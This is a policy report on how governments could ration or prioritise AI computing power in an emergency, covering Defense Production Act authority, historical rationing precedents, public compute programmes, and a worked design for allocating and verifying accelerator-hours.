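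The Act's original power to requisition property expired in 1953, so the government can use the Act to direct what a data centre does, but not to take it over. President Truman seized steel mills in 1952 without relying on that power, and the Supreme Court made him return them. The Act also doesn't allow price controls on computing power without a separate resolution from Congress.

A company that objects would probably obey under protest and seek a temporary restraining order, which a court can grant within days. Wilful disobedience is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and, under the Act itself, a fine of up to $10,000. The prison term would probably deter executives more than the fine, since a cluster of 1,000 accelerators earns more than $10,000 in an hour.

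### Is the Act still in force?

The Act was in force in early December 2026, but only until the 11th. Congress has never made Title I permanent and has extended the Act at least 53 times. The latest extensions have been short:

- On 30 September 2025 most of the Act lapsed.
- In November 2025 Congress revived it until the end of January 2026.
- In December 2025 the annual defence authorisation act extended it to 30 September 2026.
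- On 2 September 2026 a stopgap funding bill became law, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* lists the DPA among the laws that it kept going until 11 December.

If the Act lapses again, agencies can't issue new rated contracts or add ratings to existing ones. Contracts already rated continue, and the protection against damages never expires. Haynes Boone says agencies can arguably still place new orders under a rated framework contract signed before the lapse. A government that had signed such a contract with a cloud company would therefore have a reasonable claim to priority for computing power during a lapse. It is more doubtful that allocation orders would stay in force, because the clause that preserves old obligations covers those that somebody "entered into", and companies don't enter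 into set-asides voluntarily.

The Defense Production Act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the whole Gulf War, though Congress later backdated the renewal. During the lapse, the government could fall back on section 18 of the Selective Service Act, which doesn't expire and lets the president take possession of a plant that refuses a military order. Section 18 covers only "articles or materials" for the armed forces and the nuclear weapons programme, so it would work for a shipment of chips but probably not for time on somebody else's model.

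### H.R. 7688 and declared emergencies

A House bill, H.R. 7688, would renew the Defense Production Act until 2031 and narrow it. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) states that the president could then invoke Title I only for a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 on 15 April 2026.

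The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) includes an emergency condition in its subsection on controlling the civilian market, but not in its subsection on priority for government orders. On the natural reading, an agency could still put its inference jobs first in peacetime, and only economy-wide rationing would require an emergency. Even that requirement is modest, because presidents can declare national emergencies on their own authority.

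The time limit might matter more. Control of the civilian market would end after one year, with one extension of up to 180 days if the president reported to Congress that it was essential. The bill would also remove the words "or appropriate", so an order would have to be necessary for national defence. It would raise the fine for disobeying an order to $100,000. But it would keep the word "material" in the civilian-market test, so the possible gap for services would remain.

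The bill stalled after the committee vote. In June a member of the House offered the same text as an amendment to the defence authorisation bill (House Rules Committee, 2026). The Senate still had no version by mid-August. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026) contains a draft stopgap that would change one expiry date and leave the rest of Title I as it is.

### Has the government used the Act for AI computing?

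There is no public sign that the US government has used the Defense Production Act to issue a priority or allocation order for AI computing power. In August the Congressional Research Service reviewed recent uses of the Act and mentioned vaccines, munitions, minerals and energy, but no order for computing power. The second Trump administration has mostly used the Act to spend money. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported in October that the latest recipient was a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York.

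This is good evidence that nobody has ordered large-scale rationing, which would affect too many companies to stay secret. It is weaker evidence about rated orders, because agencies issue hundreds of thousands of them a year without announcing each one. Rozenshtein notes that these orders regularly cover software and IT services. At least one rated military contract has very probably moved servers up a delivery list. The public record doesn't show whether any agency has used a rating to get access to a commercial AI model ahead of other customers.

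### First claim for domestic buyers

A government can also give priority to private buyers it favours. The GAIN AI Act, which Senator Jim Banks proposed in 2025, would have barred companies from exporting advanced AI chips to China or other countries under a US arms embargo unless they certified that they had offered the chips to American customers first and had no backlog of American orders.

The Senate included the proposal in its version of the defence authorisation bill for 2026. Nvidia lobbied against it, and Congress left it out of the final law that December. The proposal would have given an American video company the same first claim on chips as an American hospital, and would have reserved none for the Pentagon. It would therefore have helped with a national shortage, but not with deciding whose work matters most.

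### Emergency powers in Europe, Britain and China

The European Union has much more power over chips than over computing time. Under its Chips Act of 2023, member states can declare a supply crisis if the Commission proposes it. The Commission can then impose priority orders on chip plants that have a special EU status or that agreed to accept such orders in return for public money. Europe makes hardly any advanced AI accelerators, so today this power would help carmakers more than it would help an agency that needs inference. The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, which has applied since May 2026, covers other crisis goods, but it only lets the Commission request priority, and a company may decline if it explains why. Member states also have their own requisition laws.

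Britain's equivalent is broader but much harder to invoke. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers facing a serious emergency can make temporary regulations, including to requisition property with or without compensation. They have to show that existing laws aren't enough and that the measures are proportionate. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones. Ministers didn't use these powers even during the COVID-19 pandemic, so they would be unlikely to use them for the first time over a shortage of accelerators alone.

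China has the clearest legal basis of the four. Under its National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010, once the state has ordered a mobilisation and its reserves fall short, officials can requisition civilian facilities, equipment, premises and supplies. Data centres fall within those categories without any argument over what counts as materials or services. Organisations and individuals must comply, and the state compensates them for direct economic losses. The government might not need to requisition data centres, because state-owned telecom companies run many of the country's large ones and it can give those companies orders directly.

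## What do wartime rationing and public computing programmes show?

Nobody appears to have rationed AI compute in an emergency, so the evidence on how this might work comes from other scarce goods. The United States rationed metals in two wars and put government medical orders first during the COVID-19 pandemic. It also pays airlines to keep aircraft on call. Several countries already give researchers and start-ups computing time, though not in emergencies.

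### When every order was urgent

In 1940 American officials began attaching priority ratings to military contracts, and manufacturers had to fill the higher-rated orders first. The ratings ran from A to C, with ten bands under each letter, so an A-1 order went ahead of an A-2.

Within about a year, so many orders had the top rating that the rating meant very little. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) gives two reasons for this "priorities inflation". An official who gave every contract an A-1 couldn't be blamed if one came in late. Contractors could also put ratings on their own orders to suppliers, and they chose A-1. In November 1941 officials split A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and later added higher ratings, up to AAA.

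Time reported that builders of railway freight cars had an A-3 rating for steel, the same as merchant ships, but that the rating was worth little because steelmakers were already overloaded with higher-priority A-1 and A-2 orders.

After Pearl Harbor the problem got much worse. In the first half of 1942 the government placed over $100 billion of war contracts, more than the economy had ever produced in a year. By June manufacturers were sending Washington as many as 130,000 applications for priority ratings a week. The ratings never expired, so old claims stayed in the queue with new ones.

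The same thing could happen with chips. Suppose five agencies each hold a top rating for 300 accelerators in a cluster of 1,000. Their orders add up to 1,500 accelerators, so the rating can't determine which orders to fill. Creating a higher grade would help only until all five agencies had it.

Today's American system has avoided this for its highest rating, DX, by requiring cabinet-level approval and using it rarely. *Covid-19 vaccine supply chains and the Defense Production Act* (Bown, 2022) reports that the Pentagon places about 300,000 rated orders a year, but that only 13 of its programmes had the DX rating in 2018. Under the health department's version of the rules, a supplier whose capacity is already filled by equally rated orders has to reject the next one. A cloud company under a similar rule would serve whichever agency ordered first, even if a later agency's need was greater.

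### Fixed quantities of metal

The War Production Board, which ran the American war economy, first tried to replace the ratings by deciding how much metal each plant could buy. From mid-1942 about 30,000 plants had to report their orders and metal stocks, but the Board lacked the staff and time to make these decisions well.

Its next attempt, the Controlled Materials Plan, covered only steel, copper and aluminium and left most of the decisions to others. It worked in five steps:

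1. Each *claimant agency*, such as the Navy or the War Department, estimated how much of each metal it needed. The War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) told the agencies to base these estimates on bills of materials, which list the metal that goes into each product.
2. The Board compared the total with the expected supply and gave each agency an allotment.
3. The agency cut its programmes to fit and divided the allotment among its main contractors.
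4. The contractors passed on allotment numbers, which were in effect ration tickets, to their subcontractors.
5. The tickets eventually reached the mills, which shipped the metal and reported the shipments to the Board.

There were seven claimant agencies at first. By August 1943 there were fourteen, and allotments were set every quarter (U.S. Naval Institute, 1943). Cheating carried a $10,000 fine, a year in prison or both, much like the penalties in the Defense Production Act today.

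Allotments improved on ratings mainly because they could run out. A Navy official could call every ship urgent, but using more steel on one ship left less for the others.

In the last quarter of 1943, the agencies asked for 19.6 million short tons of carbon steel, and the Board expected the mills to produce 15.4 million. It allotted 16.7 million, about 85% of what the agencies had requested but about 8% more than the expected supply. The agencies then passed on only 15.9 million tons to their contractors. Some had exaggerated their needs, some had cut their programmes after receiving the allotment, and some were keeping a reserve.

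### Did the plan raise production?

For decades most historians gave the plan a large share of the credit for America's war production. Eliot Janeway wrote in 1951 that it "flooded the fighting fronts with firepower", and noted that munitions output nearly doubled from 1942 to 1943.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff looked at the monthly figures instead. When the plan became compulsory in July 1943, munitions output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak, and copper production had peaked the month before. Using statistical tests, they found that growth sped up in January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, and slowed around the end of 1943, with no general acceleration when the plan began. They compare the mobilisation to a gold rush and suggest that output rose because new factories took time to build and because government contracts paid well.

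This is strong evidence that the plan didn't cause the boom, but weaker evidence about whether it sent metal to the right places, which is the purpose of rationing. The case studies suggest that any benefit from better allocation was modest. In merchant shipyards, output per hour of labour rose about 12% between the start of compulsory rationing and its peak a few months later, and most of that gain probably came from building the same ships repeatedly. In aircraft production, the office that distributed aluminium appears to have overstated its needs and then, for about two quarters, avoided cutting its plans when it received less.

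The Board announced the plan in November 1942, but it took eight months to become compulsory. That delay is probably the most useful finding for anyone planning to ration compute. The files of Ferdinand Eberstadt, the investment banker who designed the plan, deal almost entirely with finding staff. If compute rationing had taken as long to set up, it would have started only after the 38-day air war against Iran had ended.

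### Leftovers for civilians in the Korean War

Planners hoped to get through the Korean War with lighter controls. In *Red gold*, Dorn (2025) finds that these quickly proved inadequate for copper, which all but forced officials to return to the Controlled Materials Plan.

At first the revived plan covered only military and defence suppliers, while civilian manufacturers had to use whatever metal was left. They couldn't get enough, so officials extended the plan to them (Bell and Crane, 2020, *Korean War Economic Mobilization Is More Relevant to the Current Pandemic*). Similarly, if a government gave priority only to its own computing jobs, hospitals and banks would have to compete with video generators for the remaining chips.

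The materials crisis had mostly passed by early 1952. Officials had slowed the less urgent programmes, and the fighting had reached a stalemate. Supply was also growing, with American aluminium output rising from 720,000 tons in 1950 to 1.5 million in 1954, according to the Hudson Institute's *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*. The paper also says that nobody has comprehensively studied the Act's effects on the defence industry.

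Price controls hindered this expansion in at least one industry. By the summer of 1951, machine tools, which factories use to shape metal parts, had a 22-month backlog. Toolmakers refused government orders, partly because of the price ceilings. A government that fixed the price of accelerator-hours during a shortage could discourage cloud companies in the same way.

### How computing time differs from steel

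A factory manager who feared a smaller allotment next quarter could stockpile steel. An agency with the same fear could not store accelerator-hours, so it would have to keep its chips busy with unimportant work, which is harder for an inspector to notice than a pile of steel.

On the other hand, mistakes with compute are much easier to undo. Steel that has gone into the wrong tank stays there for the rest of the war. An operator can stop an inference job and start another one in minutes, often at a different site, if the second site has a copy of the model and permission to handle the data. Quarterly allotments would waste most of this flexibility. (Large training runs are less mobile, because they need thousands of closely connected chips and have to save their progress before they stop.)

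Compute rationing should also need less paperwork than wartime steel rationing did, because a few large cloud companies already meter most of the relevant capacity. A steel ticket might pass through several subcontractors before it reached a mill.

A fixed quantity means less with chips than with steel, though, because newer chips do more work in an hour. An agency with 24,000 accelerator-hours a day on old H100 chips gets much less computing power than one with the same hours on GB300s. Officials would need a conversion rate between chips, updated every year or so.

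### Masks, ventilators and vaccines

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US government went back to priority orders. GAO's *Agencies Are Taking Steps to Improve Future Use of Defense Production Act* (2021), a report by Congress's auditors, counts 73 rated contracts and orders between March 2020 and September 2021. Of these, 25 were for medical supplies such as respirators and ventilators, 20 for vaccine supplies, 17 for vaccines and treatments, and 11 for tests.

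*Evaluating the Defense Production Act* (Levin, 2025) reports that General Motors received a $489.4 million contract for 30,000 ventilators. Officials told GAO that by September 2020 companies had delivered nearly all of the roughly 181,000 ventilators on rated contracts, as well as 166.5 million respirators.

Most of the companies that GAO interviewed said the ratings had helped them get materials faster, which isn't surprising because they were a small group that had benefited from the orders. Slightly better evidence is GAO's finding that defence contractors, who had ratings, suffered less than other companies during the shortages of 1973 and early 1974. Ratings seem to help the companies that hold them, as long as not too many others have one.

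In the spring of 2020, more than ten companies with priority ratings were competing to buy meltblown fabric, a material needed for both ventilators and N95 respirators. Health officials helped them find other suppliers and other ways to make the fabric. A government short of AI accelerators would find this much harder, because TSMC makes most of the advanced ones. The government could still move some jobs to older chips or smaller models.

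Increased production ended the respirator shortage. American output of N95s rose from about 46 million a month in March 2020 to 281 million by May 2021, and four government-backed projects supplied over 50 million of the increase. New chip factories take years to build, so an emergency order allocating compute would have to last much longer before extra supply made it unnecessary.

The vaccine programme, Operation Warp Speed, managed its priority ratings closely. In *Defense Production Act is shot in the arm for Warp Speed’s mission*, an article from the military's media service, DVIDS, the programme's manufacturing lead compared the ratings to "head-of-the-line" privileges. He described tracing supply chains down to the maker of a custom screw. By February 2021 the United States had made 100 million doses available, sooner than any other economy outside China.

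The European Union's total output then overtook America's in May, and India's did so in June. By the end of the year, American plants had made 1 billion doses, India 1.6 billion and the EU more than 2.5 billion. Bown suggests that the ratings may have contributed to shortages of ingredients and equipment, because suppliers couldn't charge more for rated orders and so had less reason to expand. This is hard to prove, since the United States also had less need for further doses once it had enough for its own population.

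The effects abroad also caused political problems. Bown and Bollyky (2021) point out that because the contracts were secret, critics could assume the worst and blame the United States when they had trouble getting supplies. In 2021 the government removed the ratings from three vaccines, though FreightWaves doubted that this would help much because supplies were short. An American order that displaced foreign customers from a cloud service would probably cause similar complaints, especially if nobody could see how much capacity the government had taken.

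The clearest parallel with compute is the shortage of Tepezza, then the only drug approved in the United States for thyroid eye disease. Its maker, Horizon, had contracted for capacity at a factory run by Catalent, which makes medicines for other companies. In December 2020 Catalent cancelled Horizon's production slots to make room for rated vaccine orders, according to Fierce Pharma's *Horizon faces Tepezza disruptions as manufacturer Catalent tapped for Warp Speed*. About 2,000 patients may have gone without the drug for more than four months, according to CIDRAP's *Eye disease drug to resupply after COVID-related disruption*. One patient stopped driving on motorways because her vision was blurring again.

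Horizon had paid for time on another company's machines, much as an AI start-up does, and its contract didn't protect it. The vaccines were almost certainly worth the disruption, but Horizon's patients had no say in it. Displaced computing customers would usually get their time back faster, because chips can be switched back within minutes, while a drug company has to wait for another production slot and then for the batch to be made. They could also move to another cloud if one had spare capacity. The Tepezza case is still a good reason for a government to find out who is using a machine before taking it.

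The agencies were also short of people who knew how the Act worked. The office that ran it at FEMA, the federal disaster agency, had four full-time employees when the pandemic began. It borrowed 26 more from across the government, and many of them needed training first.

### Airliners on call

Since the early 1950s, American airlines have pledged aircraft to the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, which the Pentagon can call up in an emergency. In return, they can bid for the government's peacetime passenger and cargo business, and airlines that pledge more can get a larger share of it. The airlines still crew and maintain the aircraft when they are called up, and the government pays for the flights.

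The Pentagon can call up the fleet in three stages, from a regional crisis to full national mobilisation. Airlines have 24 hours to provide aircraft in the first two stages and 48 in the third.

It has done so only three times. The first and largest call-up was for the Gulf War of 1990 and 1991, when commercial aircraft carried more than 60% of the troops who went by air and about a quarter of the air cargo. The second was for the invasion of Iraq in 2003. In August 2021 the Pentagon called up 18 of the fleet's roughly 450 airliners to help with the evacuation from Afghanistan. The airliners flew people onwards from bases outside the country so that military aircraft could concentrate on Kabul.

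This record is encouraging because the government got the aircraft quickly without paying to keep a second fleet idle, and the airlines knew the terms beforehand. However, the airlines have worried about losing customers to competitors during a long call-up, and some became more reluctant to take part after the Gulf War.

Under a similar scheme for compute, the government could give cloud companies that pledge AI chips a larger share of its ordinary cloud contracts. This would be easier to run in some ways, because the government could use the chips remotely. But an airline can pledge the same aircraft repeatedly because it stays useful for 20 years or more, while a pledge of particular chips would lose much of its value within a few years. Cloud companies would instead have to pledge an amount of computing work on up-to-date hardware.

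The timing of demand is a more serious difference. People tend to fly less during a war, as they did in early 1991, so airlines may have aircraft to spare when the Pentagon wants them. A large cyberattack would increase demand for AI, because companies would want to check their systems at the same time as the government. Airliners can also carry soldiers with hardly any changes, while a commercial data centre can't simply start handling classified files.

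### Free and subsidised computing time

Public computing programmes are already a mild form of compute allocation. They give computing time to people the market serves badly, mostly university researchers, and normally choose among applications on merit.

| Programme | Size | Main users | Price to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource (pilot) | Equivalent to about 5,000 H100 chips in 2025 | Researchers, teachers, students, non-profits, some small businesses | Mostly free |
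| UK AI Research Resource | 5,448 Nvidia chips in Bristol and over 1,000 Intel chips in Cambridge in 2025 | Researchers, some small companies | Free |
| EU EuroHPC | About €7 billion for 2021 to 2027 | Researchers, public bodies, companies | Free for researchers |
| IndiaAI Mission | About 38,000 accelerators by late 2025 | Start-ups, researchers, students, public bodies | About 65 rupees (75 US cents) an hour |

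The figures for the American pilot and EuroHPC come from *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025). The pilot combines government supercomputers with cloud credits and other help from 26 corporate and non-profit partners. EuroHPC shares a network of European supercomputers, and companies can use it if they agree to publish their results. India's government signs up private suppliers and pays part of the user's bill, rather than owning most of the chips in its programme.

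Nagar and Eaves conclude that nearly all the American programmes are too small even for the large universities. A quick calculation supports their conclusion. Running 5,000 accelerators around the clock for a year provides 43.8 million accelerator-hours, less than a third of the about 153 million needed for the illustrative programme to test 100,000 defence suppliers, and that larger figure assumes newer, faster chips. Larger public machines are planned, including one with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips that the US Energy Department announced in October 2025 for Argonne National Laboratory.

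There is little good evidence on what these programmes achieve. Administrators can count projects and computing hours, but it is hard to know which research would have happened anyway on rented chips. The programmes also differ in whom they serve. Europe's newer "AI factories", supercomputing centres that support AI projects, serve start-ups and industry as well as scientists. India gave one start-up, Sarvam AI, the use of 4,096 H100s for six months to build an Indian language model. Officials can defend that as a national priority, but it also risks a large amount of public computing power on one company.

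Panels that compare research proposals can work faster in an emergency, when a review lasting months would be of little use. In March 2020 the White House, the Energy Department and IBM set up the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, which eventually brought together supercomputers and cloud capacity from more than 40 members. Scientists sent in short proposals, reviewers judged them, and the consortium matched each successful project with a suitable machine. It supported more than 100 projects. Members volunteered all the capacity, though, and the work was less urgent than helping a hospital under attack, since a molecular simulation could usually wait a few days for its turn.

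China has gone furthest towards treating computing power as a public utility. Its national network, begun in 2021, aims to connect data centres and supercomputers so that jobs can run wherever there is spare capacity. Under a related programme, data centres in the western provinces, where clean energy is cheaper, serve users in the east. This is possible because computing jobs are much easier to move than steel or aircraft. But Nagar and Eaves report signs that American export controls have left China short of high-end inference chips, and that Chinese buyers have been hoarding them. Connecting data centres makes better use of spare capacity, but it does little to relieve a shortage when every site is full.

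### Data centres built for the government

Governments can also have capacity built for their own use. In November 2025 Amazon's cloud business said it would invest up to $50 billion in AI computing for US federal agencies, using Nvidia's chips and its own. The plan would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity across Amazon's Secret, Top Secret and other government cloud regions. Construction was due to begin in 2026.

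This is a far bigger commitment than any of the research programmes. At the H100's power draw, 1.3 gigawatts could run around a million chips. The real number will be lower, since newer chips use more power and cooling also uses some of it.

Dedicated capacity avoids most of the problems of the other precedents. Agencies can use it without a priority rating and without displacing other customers. It is also the only one of these arrangements that helps much with secret work. Its weakness is that someone has to pay for it while it sits idle. An airline can sell seats on a pledged aircraft until the Pentagon needs it, but a cloud company can't rent out a Top Secret data centre to commercial customers when the government isn't using it.

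## How would a system for allocating computing power work, step by step?

The closest thing to an official design is the National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021). The council, a cabinet-level body that coordinates American science policy, proposed turning the volunteer computing consortium of the COVID-19 pandemic into a standing reserve for any national emergency. A programme office would run the reserve for about $2 million a year, and a separate federal body would approve its rules and activation. The plan is meant mainly for scientists and supercomputers, so it barely covers taking capacity from paying customers. Most of its steps would also work for a commercial cloud, however.

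Suppose a cloud provider has 100,000 identical accelerators, which supply 2.4 million accelerator-hours a day. The government requires the provider to set aside 10% of those hours, or 240,000 a day, and an allocation office in the Commerce Department decides which agencies get them.

### Counting the supply

The provider first reports how many chips of each type it has, where they are and how they are connected. It should list only chips that are running, because sales figures overstate the supply. The research group Epoch AI estimated that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100 chips by the end of 2025, but that only about 16 million were operating, assuming that a chip takes three months to get from sale to use.

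Most of the supply is easy to find. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, though some of it is outside the United States. The rest is harder to find, and Epoch AI has to list a significant minority of compute under "Other" owners.

The office could also count the same chips twice. OpenAI rents its capacity, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so both OpenAI and the chips' owners might report it. It would be safer to have owners report the chips and renters report only what they run on them.

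Some owners will hide chips. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. An American cloud company might be tempted to report working chips as under repair so that the 10% applies to a smaller total. The office can compare the company's report with chipmakers' delivery records and the site's electricity use, which would reveal 20,000 missing chips but probably not 500.

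### Choosing a unit

*Accelerator-hours* are the easiest unit because cloud companies already bill by them, but comparing old and new chips requires a conversion rate. The usual method converts each chip to H100-equivalents by dividing its top speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations a second.

Epoch AI warns that this conversion is approximate, because chips also differ in memory and software, and that it works best for training. A government in an emergency mostly wants inference, which often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. An agency with a fixed ration of H100-equivalents could therefore do about 77% more agent work at the end of the year than at the start.

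American export law uses a similar unit, *total processing performance* (TPP), which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Under a rule in force since 19 November 2026, an exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit also applies to the total across linked data centres, so a provider can't avoid it by splitting a customer's work between connected buildings. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. An allocation office could use this unit too, though it has the same weakness for inference.

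*Megawatts* are the hardest unit to fake, since an inspector can read a meter outside the building. OpenAI has reported its capacity in gigawatts, with 0.2 at the end of 2023 and 0.6 a year later. A site uses roughly twice the rated power of its chips, so 100,000 H100s at 700 watts each would need about 140 megawatts. But newer chips do more work per watt, and the meter doesn't show who is using them. Rationing by megawatts makes most sense when electricity is the scarce resource.

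*Tokens on a named model* come closest to what an agency wants. If the cyber agency is promised a billion tokens a day from Mythos, it doesn't need to care which chips produce them. But a token from a small model isn't worth the same as one from a large model, and the developer could meet its quota with a cheaper, compressed version of the model. The unit also ties the agency to one supplier.

A workable system would probably need to measure computing power in two units. The office would reserve accelerator-hours on a named type of chip, and the agency would check that its model produced the promised number of tokens per second on those chips.

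### Collecting the claims

Under the 2021 plan, applicants would describe how ready they were to start, how much their work would help in the crisis, which machines they needed and how they would publish the results. The council admitted that a system built for open research wouldn't suit cybersecurity or defence. An application for AI compute should also state the model, the security level, the deadline, the smallest useful amount of compute and whether the provider may interrupt the job.

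In the example, cyber defence requests 150,000 accelerator-hours a day, the military 120,000 and public health 30,000. The requests total 300,000, which is 60,000 more than the set-aside.

Before ranking these claims, the office should remove any work that the provider can't run. Suppose 50,000 of the military's hours are for classified data, which can't enter this provider's buildings. The military should claim those hours on a classified cloud instead. Removing them cuts the total to 250,000 hours and the shortage from 60,000 to 10,000, which might help more than ranking the claims carefully.

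Other jobs depend on one model or one kind of chip. The provider may not have the right to host the model a public health agency uses, or the agency's software may run only on Google's chips while the provider has Nvidia's. Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the COVID-19 consortium's executive committee advised the council to sort machines into classes for different needs, such as fast response or protected data. Agencies would then claim hours in a class they could use.

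The office should also ask whether a job needs a large model. *Plateau That Never Comes* (2026), a paper about the environmental costs of AI, recommends that companies disclose when a smaller model or ordinary software would be enough. An agency that answered this question honestly might find that it needs only a tenth of the computing hours it requested, but it has little reason to answer honestly if the hours are free.

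### Dividing the hours

If all 300,000 hours are eligible, the result depends heavily on the rule that the office applies:

| Accelerator-hours a day | Claim | Strict priority | Equal proportional cuts | Equal shares, up to the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber defence | 150,000 | 150,000 | 120,000 | 105,000 |
| Military | 120,000 | 90,000 | 96,000 | 105,000 |
| Public health | 30,000 | 0 | 24,000 | 30,000 |
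| Total | 300,000 | 240,000 | 240,000 | 240,000 |

Strict priority is reasonable when the top claim is clearly the most urgent and a partial result would be nearly useless. But here public health gets nothing, even though its full claim would use only an eighth of the set-aside.

Proportional cuts give each agency 80% of what it asked for, which rewards exaggeration. If cyber defence doubled its claim to 300,000 hours, it would get 160,000, which is more than it needs, while the military's share would fall to 64,000 and public health's to 16,000. The other agencies would notice within days and inflate their own claims.

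With equal shares, the office gives everyone the same amount, except that nobody gets more than they asked for. Public health needs only 30,000, so the other two split the remaining 210,000 equally. Cyber defence gains nothing by exaggerating its needs, because it would still get 105,000. But the rule ignores urgency, and an agency could try to get a second share by having two of its departments apply separately.

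Ranking whole agencies is crude, because the military's first 10,000 hours may be worth far more than the last 10,000 that cyber defence asked for. A better rule would give every eligible claim its smallest useful amount and rank claims only for the remaining hours. If those minimums were 90,000, 60,000 and 20,000 hours, they would use 170,000, and the office would have to rank claims for only the other 70,000.

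Whoever decides who gets computing power first should do so before the emergency and should not be one of those requesting it. The 2021 plan partly provides for this by separating the office that runs the reserve from the body that approves its rules.

### Making room on the machines

Civilian customers had been using 95% of the provider's capacity, or 2.28 million accelerator-hours a day. The set-aside leaves them 2.16 million, so they lose 120,000 hours a day, about 5% of their use. The set-aside's other 120,000 hours come from chips that had been idle.

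That 5% is an average over the day. If customers used every chip during the twelve daytime hours and 90% of the chips at night, daytime users would lose 10% of their computing power and nighttime users would lose none. The government could reduce the loss considerably by saving its less urgent work for the night.

The provider then has to decide which jobs to cut. It could easily start with features that run without a user's request, such as automatic summaries. A company that also develops models might prefer to protect its own research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) infers from Anthropic's registration statement that the company sells less inference than its customers would buy, to keep compute for research. The paper argues that a regulator worried about catastrophe should take compute for extra safety work from research rather than ration customers further.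 An allocation office that wanted to protect customers would also have to specify which uses lose compute.

Inference jobs can usually free up their computing power within minutes, though an agent ten hours into a task could lose all of that work unless it has saved its progress.

Training is harder to interrupt because thousands of chips work in sync on a single job. To free 120,000 accelerator-hours a day, the provider needs 5,000 accelerators around the clock. If it takes them from a training run that uses 20,000 and can't continue on fewer, the other 15,000 stop too. Each day they sit idle, the provider wastes 360,000 accelerator-hours to give the government 120,000. It would waste less by interrupting small jobs first, or by stopping the whole run and lending the spare chips to other customers.

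Even a well-managed interruption has a cost. A training run saves its progress at intervals and loses whatever it has done since the last save. On average:

lost accelerator-hours = accelerators × (half the time between saves + restart time)

If a run on 20,000 accelerators saves its progress every half hour and takes another half hour to restart, each interruption without notice wastes 15,000 accelerator-hours on average, or about $165,000 at $11 an hour. A few minutes' notice would let the run save first, reducing the loss to about 10,000 hours. One interruption is tolerable, but an office that interrupted the run three times a day without notice would waste about 45,000 hours, more than public health had requested.

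To avoid some of this, the 2021 plan would have agencies buy 20% more capacity than they normally need and use the extra for ordinary work until a crisis. It also calls for an exercise at least once a year. For AI compute, a useful exercise would have an agency log in, load its model and run a real job on the reserved chips, because an expired password or missing licence could delay the work just as a chip shortage could.

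### Checking who uses the hours, and for what

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, separates three things an inspector may need to know: where the chips are, who uses them and for what. Location matters a great deal for export controls but much less for a set-aside at a known data centre.

The provider's own records are the easiest evidence to get of who used the chips. They show which account ran a job, when, and on how many chips. They might show that a Pentagon account used 90,000 hours, but not whether it was analysing satellite images or drafting slides. The provider also has little reason to report waste, because it gets paid whether or not the time is used well.

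Records are useful only if they correctly identify who is using the computing power. A contractor could claim priority hours for the military and resell some of them to a commercial customer. To catch this, the provider has to identify both its own customers and anyone they resell to.

American export rules have been moving in this direction. In January 2026, as part of a policy of selling certain chips to China, the administration began to require bank-style identity checks on chipmakers' customers and on those customers' customers (Astral Codex Ten). The rule of 19 November makes it important for data centres to know where a customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters. The Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule wants to stop companies from getting round the chip controls by renting machines in third countries (BIS 2026). Data centres that already serve such companies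 above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. An allocation office could use the same customer files, but they show only who the customer is.

Inspections would help if they were unannounced. The Chip Security Act, which Congress was still negotiating in mid-November, would let the Commerce Department choose among several ways to check that exported chips haven't been diverted, including "periodic" audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that an operator who knows the date can move the evidence beforehand. Rehman has no legal background, but the objection is hard to dispute. It applies equally to an agency that could alter its list of computing jobs before an auditor arrives.

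Researchers have made more progress on distinguishing training from inference. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the power supply of a single H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of work. A detector learned the patterns of permitted work (inference and idling) and raised an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

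The detector needed no examples of cheating. This is an advantage because, Kimpson reports, detection by an earlier system that had learned from examples fell to 43% against one disguise it hadn't seen. But the detector relies on recordings of permitted work to set its alarm level. When Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 stretches used for this, the detector completely missed one kind of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. An operator would therefore need to corrupt only a minute and a half of the recording to hide that kind of training. The experiment also used a very small model on one chip, and a large cluster may behave differently.

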